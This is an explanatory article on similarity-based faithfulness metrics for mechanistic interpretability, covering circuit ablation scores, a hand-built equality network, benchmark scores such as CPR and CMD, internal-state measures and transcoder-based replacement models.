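# Similarity-based faithfulness metrics for explanations of neural network internals

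## What a faithful explanation of a network's internals is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Present-day chatbots and image classifiers are built on neural networks. Anyone who has a copy of a network can list every number in it and still have little idea how it arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain what happens inside. Researchers usually test an explanation by scoring how closely it resembles the network, and they call it faithful when it does. They may compare outputs, values inside the network, or how the network and the explanation react when someone alters them. The scores from these comparisons are called similarity-based faithfulness metrics. The problem is that two explanations can both resemble a network closely and still disagree about how it works.

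### Networks, activations and mechanisms

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. This function is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The result is the unit's activation for that input. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from input to input.

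In large networks, the parts of interest are often bigger than single units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the two main components of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Attention heads mostly carry information from one position in a text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons transform the information at each position. Each component's activation is a vector, or list of numbers.

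A training procedure adjusts the weights of a large network step by step until the outputs fit a body of examples, so the people who built the network typically do not know what method it learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this situation to that of a physicist who can measure and move every atom in a system but does not understand the system as a whole.

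The interpretability researcher, like the physicist, lacks the mechanism, meaning the parts of the system and the causal relations among them that produce a given behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the notion comes from the philosophy of science. The paper repeats a common argument for looking inside a network, that many different algorithms can solve the same task, so success at the task does not reveal which one the network uses. It adds that mechanisms nest, and that no single level of description is the only correct one. For example, the firing of a neuron is a single step in one account of the brain, while in a finer account it has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels.

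We can judge whether an explanation is faithful only after specifying its target, meaning the particular network, mechanism, behaviour, level of detail and set of inputs it covers. For example, an explanation of how a language model adds two-digit numbers can be faithful without describing how the same model conjugates French verbs.

### Four forms of explanation

Researchers have offered explanations of network internals in several shapes, and four of them matter for the scores.

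A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour. A well-known example in language models is a pair of attention heads that together help the model pick up a pattern from its input text. Barez and colleagues describe one line of circuit research in which a circuit counts as successful if it recovers the network's performance on a set of inputs that exercise the behaviour.

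A surrogate is a simpler model that researchers substitute for the network, or for part of it, and compare with the original. An example is a short list of if-then rules fitted to the decisions of a network that screens loan applications. Unlike a circuit, a surrogate contains no pieces of the network. Its parts may reproduce the network's answers without reproducing how the network reaches them.

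A high-level algorithm is something like a flow chart. Its variables stand for things people can easily understand, such as whether two objects are the same, and each variable has a rule that determines its value from the values of others. To claim that a network runs such an algorithm, one has to specify an alignment map, which is a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Whether the explanation counts as faithful can depend heavily on what kinds of function are allowed as alignment maps.

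The last form is a description in words, such as "this neuron stands for the colour blue". According to Barez and colleagues, this description would be supported if the neuron's activation were large wherever the word "blue" occurs and close to zero elsewhere, and if changing the activation moved the network's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons do not meet this standard because they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The survey also cites 2025 work by Hewitt and colleagues which suggests that parts of a network's computation may have no faithful description in natural language.

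### Plausibility, behaviour and steps

Plausibility is the degree to which people find an explanation convincing, so it depends on the audience as much as on the explanation. For example, a heat map over an image marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's output, and a map that highlights the dog in a picture of a dog looks right to almost everyone. But Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that some methods for drawing such maps are insensitive to the network's parameters. A map that hardly changes when the weights change cannot reveal much about what the network learned, even if it looks right. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) similarly warn against "just-so" stories that have no connection with a model's internal workings. A complete printout of the weights, by contrast, is entirely faithful but does not help anyone understand the network.

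Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if its outputs agree with the network's outputs, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps agree with the steps inside the network. They make the second kind precise by requiring the activations to match layer by layer. Suppose that a small network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, by first forming *a* + *b* in one unit and then adding *c*. An explanation that says the network first adds *b* and *c*, and then *a*, predicts every output correctly but gets the steps wrong, so it has behavioural faithfulness but lacks explanatory faithfulness.

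Their definition presupposes an ur-explanation for the explanation to agree with. This is the idealised account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and they argue that each network has only one. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition into parts, and would rather judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. One can accept much of this and still keep the notion of explanatory faithfulness. Once the target fixes a level of detail, whether the network takes the steps that the explanation attributes to it at that level is still a factual question. The adding network does not take the steps that its explanation attributes to it.

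### Ablation and interchange intervention

One can check an explanation by comparing it with the behavior of the unmodified network, or by changing something inside the network and observing the output. Two such interventions recur throughout the literature.

To remove a component's contribution, ablation replaces its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. On the input (1, 2, 3), the adding network computes 1 + 2 = 3 in its intermediate unit and outputs 6. With the unit set to zero, the network outputs 3, so the unit contributed the other 3. The choice of replacement can matter because the unit may never be zero on a real input, and setting it to zero would then give the rest of the network activations it doesn't normally receive.

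An interchange intervention is more specific. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, while setting some activations to the values they take on another input, the source. If the base is (1, 2, 3) as before and the source is (4, 5, 9), the intermediate unit holds 4 + 5 = 9 on the source. Putting this 9 into the run on the base gives an output of 9 + 3 = 12, as expected if the unit holds *a* + *b*. If it held *b* + *c*, the source would supply 5 + 9 = 14, the base would add its own *a* of 1, and the output would be 15. A single intervention can therefore distinguish two explanations that no comparison of ordinary outputs can, provided both explanations refer to the same unit.

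### The equality network and two explanations of it

Real networks are a poor place to learn how well these scores work, because nobody knows the true mechanism in advance. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a network with hand-set weights that is small enough to compute on paper. It takes two pairs of binary inputs, *x*1 to *x*4. Its task is to decide whether the pairs have the same relation, meaning that the two values are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Psychologists have long used tasks of this type to test for abstract thought, since solving them requires comparing relations.

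The equality network has two layers of four units between its inputs and its single output *Y*. In the table, H1 to H4 are the units of the first layer and K1 to K4 are those of the second. Each row gives a unit's weighted sum, then its activation after ReLU on two inputs.

| Unit | Weighted sum | Input (1, 0, 0, 1) | Input (1, 1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | x1 − x2 | 1 | 0 |
| H2 | x2 − x1 | 0 | 0 |
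| H3 | x3 − x4 | 0 | 0 |
| H4 | x4 − x3 | 1 | 1 |
| K1 | H1 + H2 − H3 − H4 | 0 | 0 |
| K2 | H3 + H4 − H1 − H2 | 0 | 1 |
| K3 | H1 + H2 | 1 | 0 |
| K4 | H3 + H4 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | K1 + K2 − 0.99 × K3 − 0.99 × K4 | 0 | 0.01 |

An output of 0 means "same relation" and anything above 0 means "different relations". In (1, 0, 0, 1) both pairs are unequal. The weighted sum for *Y* is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, so the answer is "same". In (1, 1, 0, 1) the first pair is equal and the second is not. The sum is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is "different".

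The paper's text gives the last two weights as +0.99, which must be a mistake. With plus signs, the input (1, 0, 0, 1) would produce 1.98, which gives the wrong answer, and so would the other three inputs in which both pairs are unequal. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* from which this one derives has the minus signs in its output formula. The network also doesn't need K3 and K4 to get the right answers. K1 + K2 is already 0 when the relations match and 1 when they differ, so ablating K3 and K4 to zero would not change any of the 16 answers.

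Two high-level algorithms can each be treated as an explanation of this network. The pairwise explanation has one variable for each pair. B1 is 1 if *x*1 equals *x*2 and 0 otherwise, B2 does the same for *x*3 and *x*4, and the output C is 1, for "same relation", if B1 equals B2. Geiger and colleagues align B1 with the units H1 and H2, B2 with H3 and H4, and C with *Y*. Under this alignment the pairwise explanation is true by construction. They call it a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network.

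The other algorithm comes from the same paper, which uses it to show that a change of variables can turn one causal model into another. As an explanation of the equality network, it is a rival to the pairwise explanation because it makes at least one different claim about the mechanism. It too has a variable for the first pair, D1, which is 1 if *x*1 equals *x*2, but nothing else in the algorithm uses D1. A second variable, D2, computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. If the rival were true, the network would compute whether the first pair is equal and then not use the result. In the actual network, however, H1 and H2 feed three of the four units in the next layer.

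On (1, 1, 0, 1), the pairwise explanation has B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, which differ, so its output is 0. The rival has D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, and its output is also 0. The two explanations agree on all 16 inputs, where the correct answer is "same" for eight and "different" for the other eight, and the network agrees with both. Any metric that compares only outputs therefore gives both explanations a perfect score. Finding the relation of the first pair among the activations doesn't distinguish them either, because B1 and D1 have the same value on every input. Intervening on that variable looks more promising, but the result will depend on where in the network the rival's proponents are allowed to locate it. A metric is discriminating if it reliably scores a true explanation above its false rivals. Which kind of metric, if any, is discriminating even in a case this small?

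## Agreement of outputs

When an explanation is a surrogate or an algorithm, researchers can run it on the same inputs as the network and count how often the outputs agree. Both explanations of the equality network match it on all 16 inputs. Circuits are harder to test because a few attention heads from a language model cannot run without input from the rest of the model. The researcher has to decide what to feed them in place of that input.

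### Scoring a circuit, step by step

The first step is to choose a task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define a task as a set of inputs with their correct answers, plus a function that turns the model's output into a number. The most studied task in this literature is indirect object identification, in which a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Language models give every possible next word a raw score called a logit. The usual output measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

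The second step is to ablate everything outside the circuit. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, do this connection by connection in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 32,491 connections between its components. They pair each prompt with a corrupted prompt, in which the second "John" becomes a third name such as "Sally", so that the model has little reason to prefer "Mary" to "John". Then they run the model on the original prompt. Each component adds up what the earlier components send it. Wherever a connection lies outside the circuit, they swap in what the sender produced on the corrupted prompt. The input to a component *v* is therefore a sum over all earlier components *u*:

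Σ [ *i*(*u*,*v*) · *z*(*u*) + (1 − *i*(*u*,*v*)) · *z*′(*u*) ]

Here *z*(*u*) is the output of *u* in the current run, *z*′(*u*) is its output on the corrupted prompt, and *i*(*u*,*v*) is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. If the circuit includes every connection, this is the ordinary model, and if it includes none, the model behaves as if it had read the corrupted prompt.

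The last step compares the ablated model with the full network on each prompt and averages the results. In the general formula that Shi and colleagues give, the faithfulness of a circuit *C* to a network *M* is

*E* [ *F*(*M*, *C*, *x*, *y*) ]

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is its right answer, *E* is the average over the task's prompts, and *F* is any measure of how alike the two outputs are on one prompt. *F* is often a distance, in which case a lower score means a more faithful circuit.

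One common choice of *F* is the absolute or squared difference between the network's output measure and the circuit's. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two assign to all possible next words. It is the sum, over all these words, of the network's probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the network's probability to the circuit's. The KL divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so it reflects changes that the logit difference misses, such as a circuit starting to favour "Sally". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) scores faithfulness with the KL divergence at the last position of the prompt.

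The third and most popular choice is the recovered share:

( *m*(*C*) − *m*(∅) ) / ( *m*(*M*) − *m*(∅) )

Here *m* is the average logit difference and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. The share is 0 when the circuit's average logit difference equals the fully ablated network's, and 1 when it equals the full network's. Some researchers leave out *m*(∅) and divide the circuit's logit difference by the full network's.

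All of these scores depend only on which components and connections the circuit keeps. If two researchers name the same attention heads but disagree about what the heads compute, their explanations get the same score.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a network has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts, a circuit has logit differences of 6 and 0, and the fully ablated network has a logit difference of 0. The KL divergence in the table is calculated as if the right and wrong answers were the only possible words.

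| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's logit difference | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Recovered share | 200% | 0% | 100% |
| Absolute difference | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Squared difference | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| KL divergence | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The circuit recovers 100% on average, although it is off by 3 on each prompt and gives the two answers equal probability on the second. Its overshoot on the first prompt cancels its shortfall on the second. The distances prevent this cancellation because they count errors in both directions as positive before averaging. The KL divergence is also much larger on the second prompt, because the probability of the right answer drops to 50% there, while on the first it only rises from 95% to 99.8%.

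Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the circuit that Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The share of the network's logit difference that the circuit recovered varied greatly from prompt to prompt. The middle half of the prompts spanned a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, as one would expect when the network's logit difference, the divisor, is close to zero. The three researchers concluded that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts.

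They also found that the order of averaging and dividing matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the network's. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. For example, if the network's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5 and the circuit's are both 3, the first method gives 100%, while the second averages 300% and 60% to give 180%.

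Another defect of the recovered share is that it can exceed 1, as a study of garden-path sentences shows. These sentences at first suggest the wrong structure. After "The guitarist knew the song", for instance, most readers expect a full stop, but the sentence may continue with "was too long". Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the features that push a small model, Pythia-70m, towards one reading or the other. (A feature here is a pattern of activation that a separately trained network, a sparse autoencoder, has picked out.) Their circuit for sentences like this had 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20, while their circuit for a second type, such as "After the politician signed the bill", had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48.

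A similarity score should be highest when the two things compared are the same, but the recovered share is 1 when the circuit's preference matches the network's and keeps rising as the circuit's preference grows stronger. A score of 3.48 means that, measured from the fully ablated baseline, the circuit's preference between the two continuations is about three and a half times as strong as the network's. Ranking circuits by this number would place this circuit above one that matched the network exactly. Hanna and Mueller instead took both scores as signs of missing features. They suggested that the second circuit lacked many features that favour the garden-path reading and would have limited its preference. When they included weaker features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, but getting close took many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand.

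### How much the ablation matters

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the test. They identified six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths;
- what values to put in;
- at which positions in the text;
- whether to destroy the signal from a clean prompt or restore it in a corrupted one;
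- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

Among the seven earlier works they surveyed, no two had made the same six choices.

The scores varied widely with the ablation method. Ablating connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores. When they ablated connections and respected the text positions that the circuit specifies, which is the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, the median was well over 100%. Scores fell when they ablated at every position, and also when they replaced average activations with activations from individual corrupted prompts (resample ablation). Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one. Averaging activations over more prompts gave higher scores.

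In another of their cases, a larger model had to recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When all its activations were replaced with averages, the model got about 33% right, the same as guessing. When they were replaced with activations from corrupted prompts, it got 0%, because each corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. Both procedures are supposed to remove the model's knowledge, but the second also adds false information.

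Miller and colleagues themselves defended this variety, writing that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." In their view, researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit for indirect object identification to include whatever makes the model predict a name as the next word. If they take that for granted and ask only how the model picks the right name, they should use averages over similar prompts, which keep what the prompts have in common and remove what differs between them.

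Miller and colleagues supported this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a written program, so its mechanism was known. The program reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and resample ablation leaves it intact, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. An earlier evaluation had used the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth while testing search methods that used resampling or approximated it, and the methods seemed to recover the circuit imperfectly. Once Miller and colleagues made the ablations match and had every method search over connections, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

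The defence succeeds for the choice of whether to track positions, because that choice depends on what the explanation is meant to explain, and researchers can settle it before they compute any score. The defence does not justify the rest of the variation. A researcher who averages over more prompts, or who divides before averaging, is still asking the same question about the network. Some of the six choices also have a right answer. For example, as Miller and colleagues say, researchers should test a circuit made of connections by ablating connections.

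Zero ablation can give a network activations unlike those it normally produces, so a low score may mean that the network broke down rather than that the circuit lacks an important part. Replacing activations with their averages reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes this risk and adds that averages remove variation the model may depend on. The paper still uses averages because even part of causal scrubbing, a stricter test, proved much harder to pass. Causal scrubbing swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference.

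The equality network's answers do not change under mean or zero ablation of K3 and K4, but if the two units take their values from an input with two unequal pairs, every "different" turns into "same". The first two tests support the claim that K3 and K4 have no effect on the answer, and the third refutes it. Each ablation may well address a legitimate question, but a claim that goes beyond one ablation needs evidence from several.

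### Overlap with a reference circuit

Checking whether a new circuit contains the same parts as a circuit that people already trust does not avoid these difficulties. Several groups evaluated their search methods this way, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that such overlap cannot stand in for faithfulness.

Their main example was edge attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients, the rates at which the output changes as activations change, to estimate the effect of every connection. Earlier work had shown that its circuits share many components with circuits found by hand. On subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a verb like "are", the method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. Unlike other methods, it did not give a high score to the connection from the input to the first multi-layer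 perceptron. The circuit can't do the task without that connection, but a measure of overlap counts it as one item among hundreds.

They also ran the circuit for each task on the other tasks. The circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for matching capitals to countries had a node overlap of 0.58, meaning that 58% of the components in either circuit were in both. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit achieved only 0.20 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference. Across all pairs of tasks, the correlation between node overlap and faithfulness was high, at 0.86, but the extreme cases are obvious, since circuits with almost nothing in common will fail on each other's tasks and identical circuits will succeed. At moderate overlaps, where a prediction would be useful, overlap predicted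 faithfulness poorly.

The reference circuit was found with a particular ablation, so comparing circuits brings back the choice of ablation that the comparison was supposed to avoid.

Researchers still compute overlap, but more often to see how stable circuits are. Li and Subramani (2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) used two search methods to extract circuits of attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons for six tasks in five models. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. At least at this level of detail, a circuit's components seem to depend more on the search method than on the task.

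### The benchmark and what came after

The main attempt at a common standard is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It fixes the tasks, the models and the corrupted version of every prompt, and evaluates all circuits by resample ablation. This removes much of the freedom that Miller and colleagues described, but the result still depends on the ablation. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, circuits that edge attribution patching found with corrupted prompts were about ten times closer to the network than those it found with average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage because the evaluation also uses corrupted prompts.

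They also observed that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that help the model perform a task, and others wanted every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. The benchmark has a score for each. If *f*(*k*) is the recovered share of a circuit that contains at most a proportion *k* of the network's connections, then

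integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*

integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In practice the benchmark measures *f* at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the network and estimates the areas from those. A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. Because the score covers many sizes, a search method cannot do well just by picking a convenient one.

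On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, random circuits have a CMD of 0.75, and the best methods score 0.02 or 0.03. If circuits recover nothing until they contain half of the network, and the share they recover then rises linearly to 1, the CMD would be exactly 0.75 and the CPR would be 0.25.

CPR has the same defect as the recovered share. A series of circuits that matched the network at every size would have a CPR of 1, but higher values count as better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition on the benchmark, in which one entry had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on this task in GPT-2 small. The two numbers cannot describe the same circuits, because a CPR of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43. The entry must have supplied one series of circuits that boosts the right answer and another that imitates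 the network.

CMD is much closer to a measure of similarity. Still, it takes the absolute value only after averaging over prompts, so the circuit with logit differences of 6 and 0 would get a perfect score at its size. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises a different objection. A method that correctly identifies strong harmful components will include them in its circuits, which lowers the recovered share and worsens the CMD. This seems right for small circuits, where a harmful component may enter before the helpful ones it normally counteracts. Once a circuit is large enough to hold both, the recovered share should return towards 1, and leaving out the harmful component would then worsen the CMD.

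Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, object to the weight that both scores give to large circuits. Half of the area covers circuits with at least half of the network's connections, where nearly every method succeeds. Their circuit recognition score averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight, and caps the recovered share at 1. They compare two series of circuits for subject–verb agreement in the model Qwen3-1.7B, one that recovers the behaviour from the smallest sizes onwards and one that recovers nothing until about 1% of the network and then overshoots.

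| Score (higher is better) | Early series | Late series |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Circuit recognition score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The new score reverses the ranking, but its cap at 1 is a weakness because a circuit with a recovered share of 3.48 receives no penalty for the excess.

Other practices have changed since 2024. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with a second ablation method and reached the same conclusions. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses average activations for its main results and zero ablation as a check, and finds that faithfulness varies more with zero ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD on the benchmark.

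Some papers still use their own scales. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) calculates a recovered share whose zero point is a model with all attention heads and neurons ablated. When it tests a circuit, however, it leaves the attention heads and the neurons of the early layers intact, so even an empty circuit could score above zero.

Researchers have also begun to report what happens when they remove the circuit and keep the rest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' "kill" score is the loss in logit difference from ablating the circuit, as a share of the loss from ablating every candidate component. Their "net" score is kill minus the average damage that the same ablation does to other tasks. Methods rank differently on these scores than on faithfulness. One search method had the best worst-case faithfulness of the methods compared, but its worst net score was slightly negative,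 so in that case removing the circuit hurt other tasks more, on average, than the circuit's own task. Their own method did better on kill and net, partly because they trained it to find components whose removal matters.

Li and Subramani's results suggest that circuits should be tested for task specificity. With one of their two search methods, removing a task's own circuit of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuit for another task. With the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. Many of these components evidently matter to the model across tasks, so a circuit can be faithful largely because it includes them, even if it identifies nothing particular to the task.

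## Agreement of internal states

One can compare the steps of an explanation with the steps inside the network, instead of comparing outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider an explanation *E* faithful to a network *M* over a distribution of inputs *D* to the extent that, at each layer *i*, the activations *s*ᵢ that *E* gives closely match the activations *x*ᵢ of *M*. They also want the explanation to be "runnable", like pseudocode that someone could turn into a working program, and they want to be able to locate each of its stages in the network's layers.

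There is good reason to expect agreement of internal states to indicate faithfulness. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) points out that two sorting algorithms forced to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

### What "closely match" leaves open

The definition does not specify which distance to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and say that one can only interpret a network at a given scale and metric of precision. They add that the choice of metric depends on what the interpreter wants the explanation for.

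Three measures are common. Let *x* be the network's activation vector at some layer, *s* the explanation's version of it, *x̄* the average of *x* over all inputs, and *E* the average over inputs:

mean squared error = *E* ‖*s* − *x*‖²

cosine similarity = (*s* · *x*) / (‖*s*‖ ‖*x*‖)

variance explained = 1 − *E* ‖*s* − *x*‖² / *E* ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

The bars denote vector length, and *s* · *x* is the sum of the products of matching entries. Mean squared error grows with the size of the activations, so the layers with the largest activations dominate its sum across layers. Cosine similarity compares only directions, and doubling every number in *s* leaves it unchanged. Variance explained is comparable across layers because it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an explanation that always predicts the average, but someone still has to decide how much each layer counts. An explanation that scores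 0.99 on seventeen layers and 0 on an eighteenth averages 0.94, even if the network makes its decision in the eighteenth.

A more basic gap in the definition is that it does not say how to convert between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations. In the equality network, the units H1 and H2 are both 0 if the first pair is equal. If it is unequal, one of them is 1, and which one depends on which input is larger. The pairwise explanation has a single variable, B1, which is 1 for an equal pair and 0 otherwise. B1 can be computed exactly from the activations, as 1 − H1 − H2, but the activations cannot always be recovered from B1, because either unit may be active when B1 = 0. The best guess is then 0.5 for each. Over the four possible first pairs, this gives a mean squared error of 0.25 against a total variance of 0.375. The pairwise explanation is true by construction, but it scores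 1 for predicting B1 from the activations and 0.33 for predicting the activations from B1, measured by variance explained.

Its false rival can do equally well if each explanation may combine its variables in any way to predict the activations. D1 has the same value as B1 on every input, and D1 and D2 together determine B2, so the two explanations carry exactly the same information about every unit. Requiring stages to be locatable would break the tie if D2 had to sit in a later layer than H3 and H4, because the rival would then make no prediction about those two units. But the rival computes D2 directly from the inputs, so its proponents can place D2 in the first layer too.

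### High scores and lost behaviour

Even when the translation is settled, an explanation can score highly yet lose everything that matters to the output. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. The first is ±√99 (about ±9.95), the second is ±1, and all four combinations are equally common. The variances are 99 and 1, so the second number carries 1% of the total. The network answers "yes" if the second number is positive and "no" if it is negative, and ignores the first. An explanation that reproduces the first number and leaves the second at its average of zero captures 99% of the variance but loses the information that determines the answer. An explanation that does the reverse keeps that information but captures only 1% of the variance.

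| | Omits the second number | Omits the first number |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1 | 99 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.995 | 0.1 |
| Variance explained | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Correct answers | 50% | 100% |

The explanation with excellent scores gives the same answer to every input, while the one with very poor scores is right every time. The first explanation is better if the goal is to capture everything the layer contains, but it is useless for understanding how the network decides between "yes" and "no".

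A natural fix is to replace the network's activations with the explanation's, run the remaining layers as usual and check whether the output stays the same. Researchers routinely do this with surrogates trained to imitate parts of a network.

### Surrogates made of sparse features

A sparse autoencoder approximates the activation at one point in a network as a sum of a few features. A transcoder takes the input to a multi-layer perceptron and predicts its output, also with only a few features active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders trained on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and human interpretability.

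Olah thinks that researchers, himself included, did not appreciate at the time how big a change it was to move from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes what the activations contain. Poorly chosen features make the network's computation harder to follow, but they don't mislead anyone about what the activations contain. A transcoder replaces a computation, so it can produce the right result using a different mechanism from the network's.

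The most ambitious use of transcoders so far comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of the perceptrons at that layer and all later ones. If *y*ℓ is the true output of the perceptron at layer ℓ and *ŷ*ℓ the predicted one, training minimises

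Σℓ ‖*ŷ*ℓ − *y*ℓ‖² + a penalty on active features

The first term is a squared error summed over layers, so the training objective is itself the kind of similarity score that Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition requires. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, and an average of 88 were active per word or word fragment. Its average normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%.

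When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the perceptrons with this transcoder, the resulting "replacement model" matched the original's most likely next word on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it used only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, the drop shows that modest errors at each layer can have a large effect on the output. Each layer passes its errors on to the next, and the transcoder then receives activations unlike those it was trained on.

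To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a local replacement model. It adds back the transcoder's errors on that prompt and holds fixed the network's attention patterns (which positions the attention heads draw on) and the numbers that rescale its activations. Every activation and output then matches the original exactly, but a surrogate can easily achieve this on one prompt if it may include a correction for its own errors. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. They compare the local model to an approximation of a curve near a point, which is accurate at the point and becomes less so further away.

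They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, the words of the prompt, possible outputs and the corrections, which they call error nodes. Two scores measure how much the graph relies on features rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error node. Suppose the output receives 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, and that the feature receives 60% of its input from the prompt and 40% from another error node. The replacement score is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit for the share of each important node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a set of ordinary transcoders, one for each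 layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

Both scores depend heavily on the prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, which it refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The scores also capture little of what the local model holds fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. A graph could omit this even if all its influence traced back to the prompt.

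More fundamentally, both scores compare the surrogate's features with its corrections, and they count a feature that does the wrong computation as much as one that does the right one. So Ameisen and colleagues also changed features and measured the effects. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. They then made matching changes in the local replacement model and in the network. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The gap widened considerably over further layers.

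Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations better, but this did not make the surrogate respond more faithfully to perturbations. The direction of the effects was, if anything, slightly less faithful, and their size was less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size come from holding the rescaling numbers fixed.

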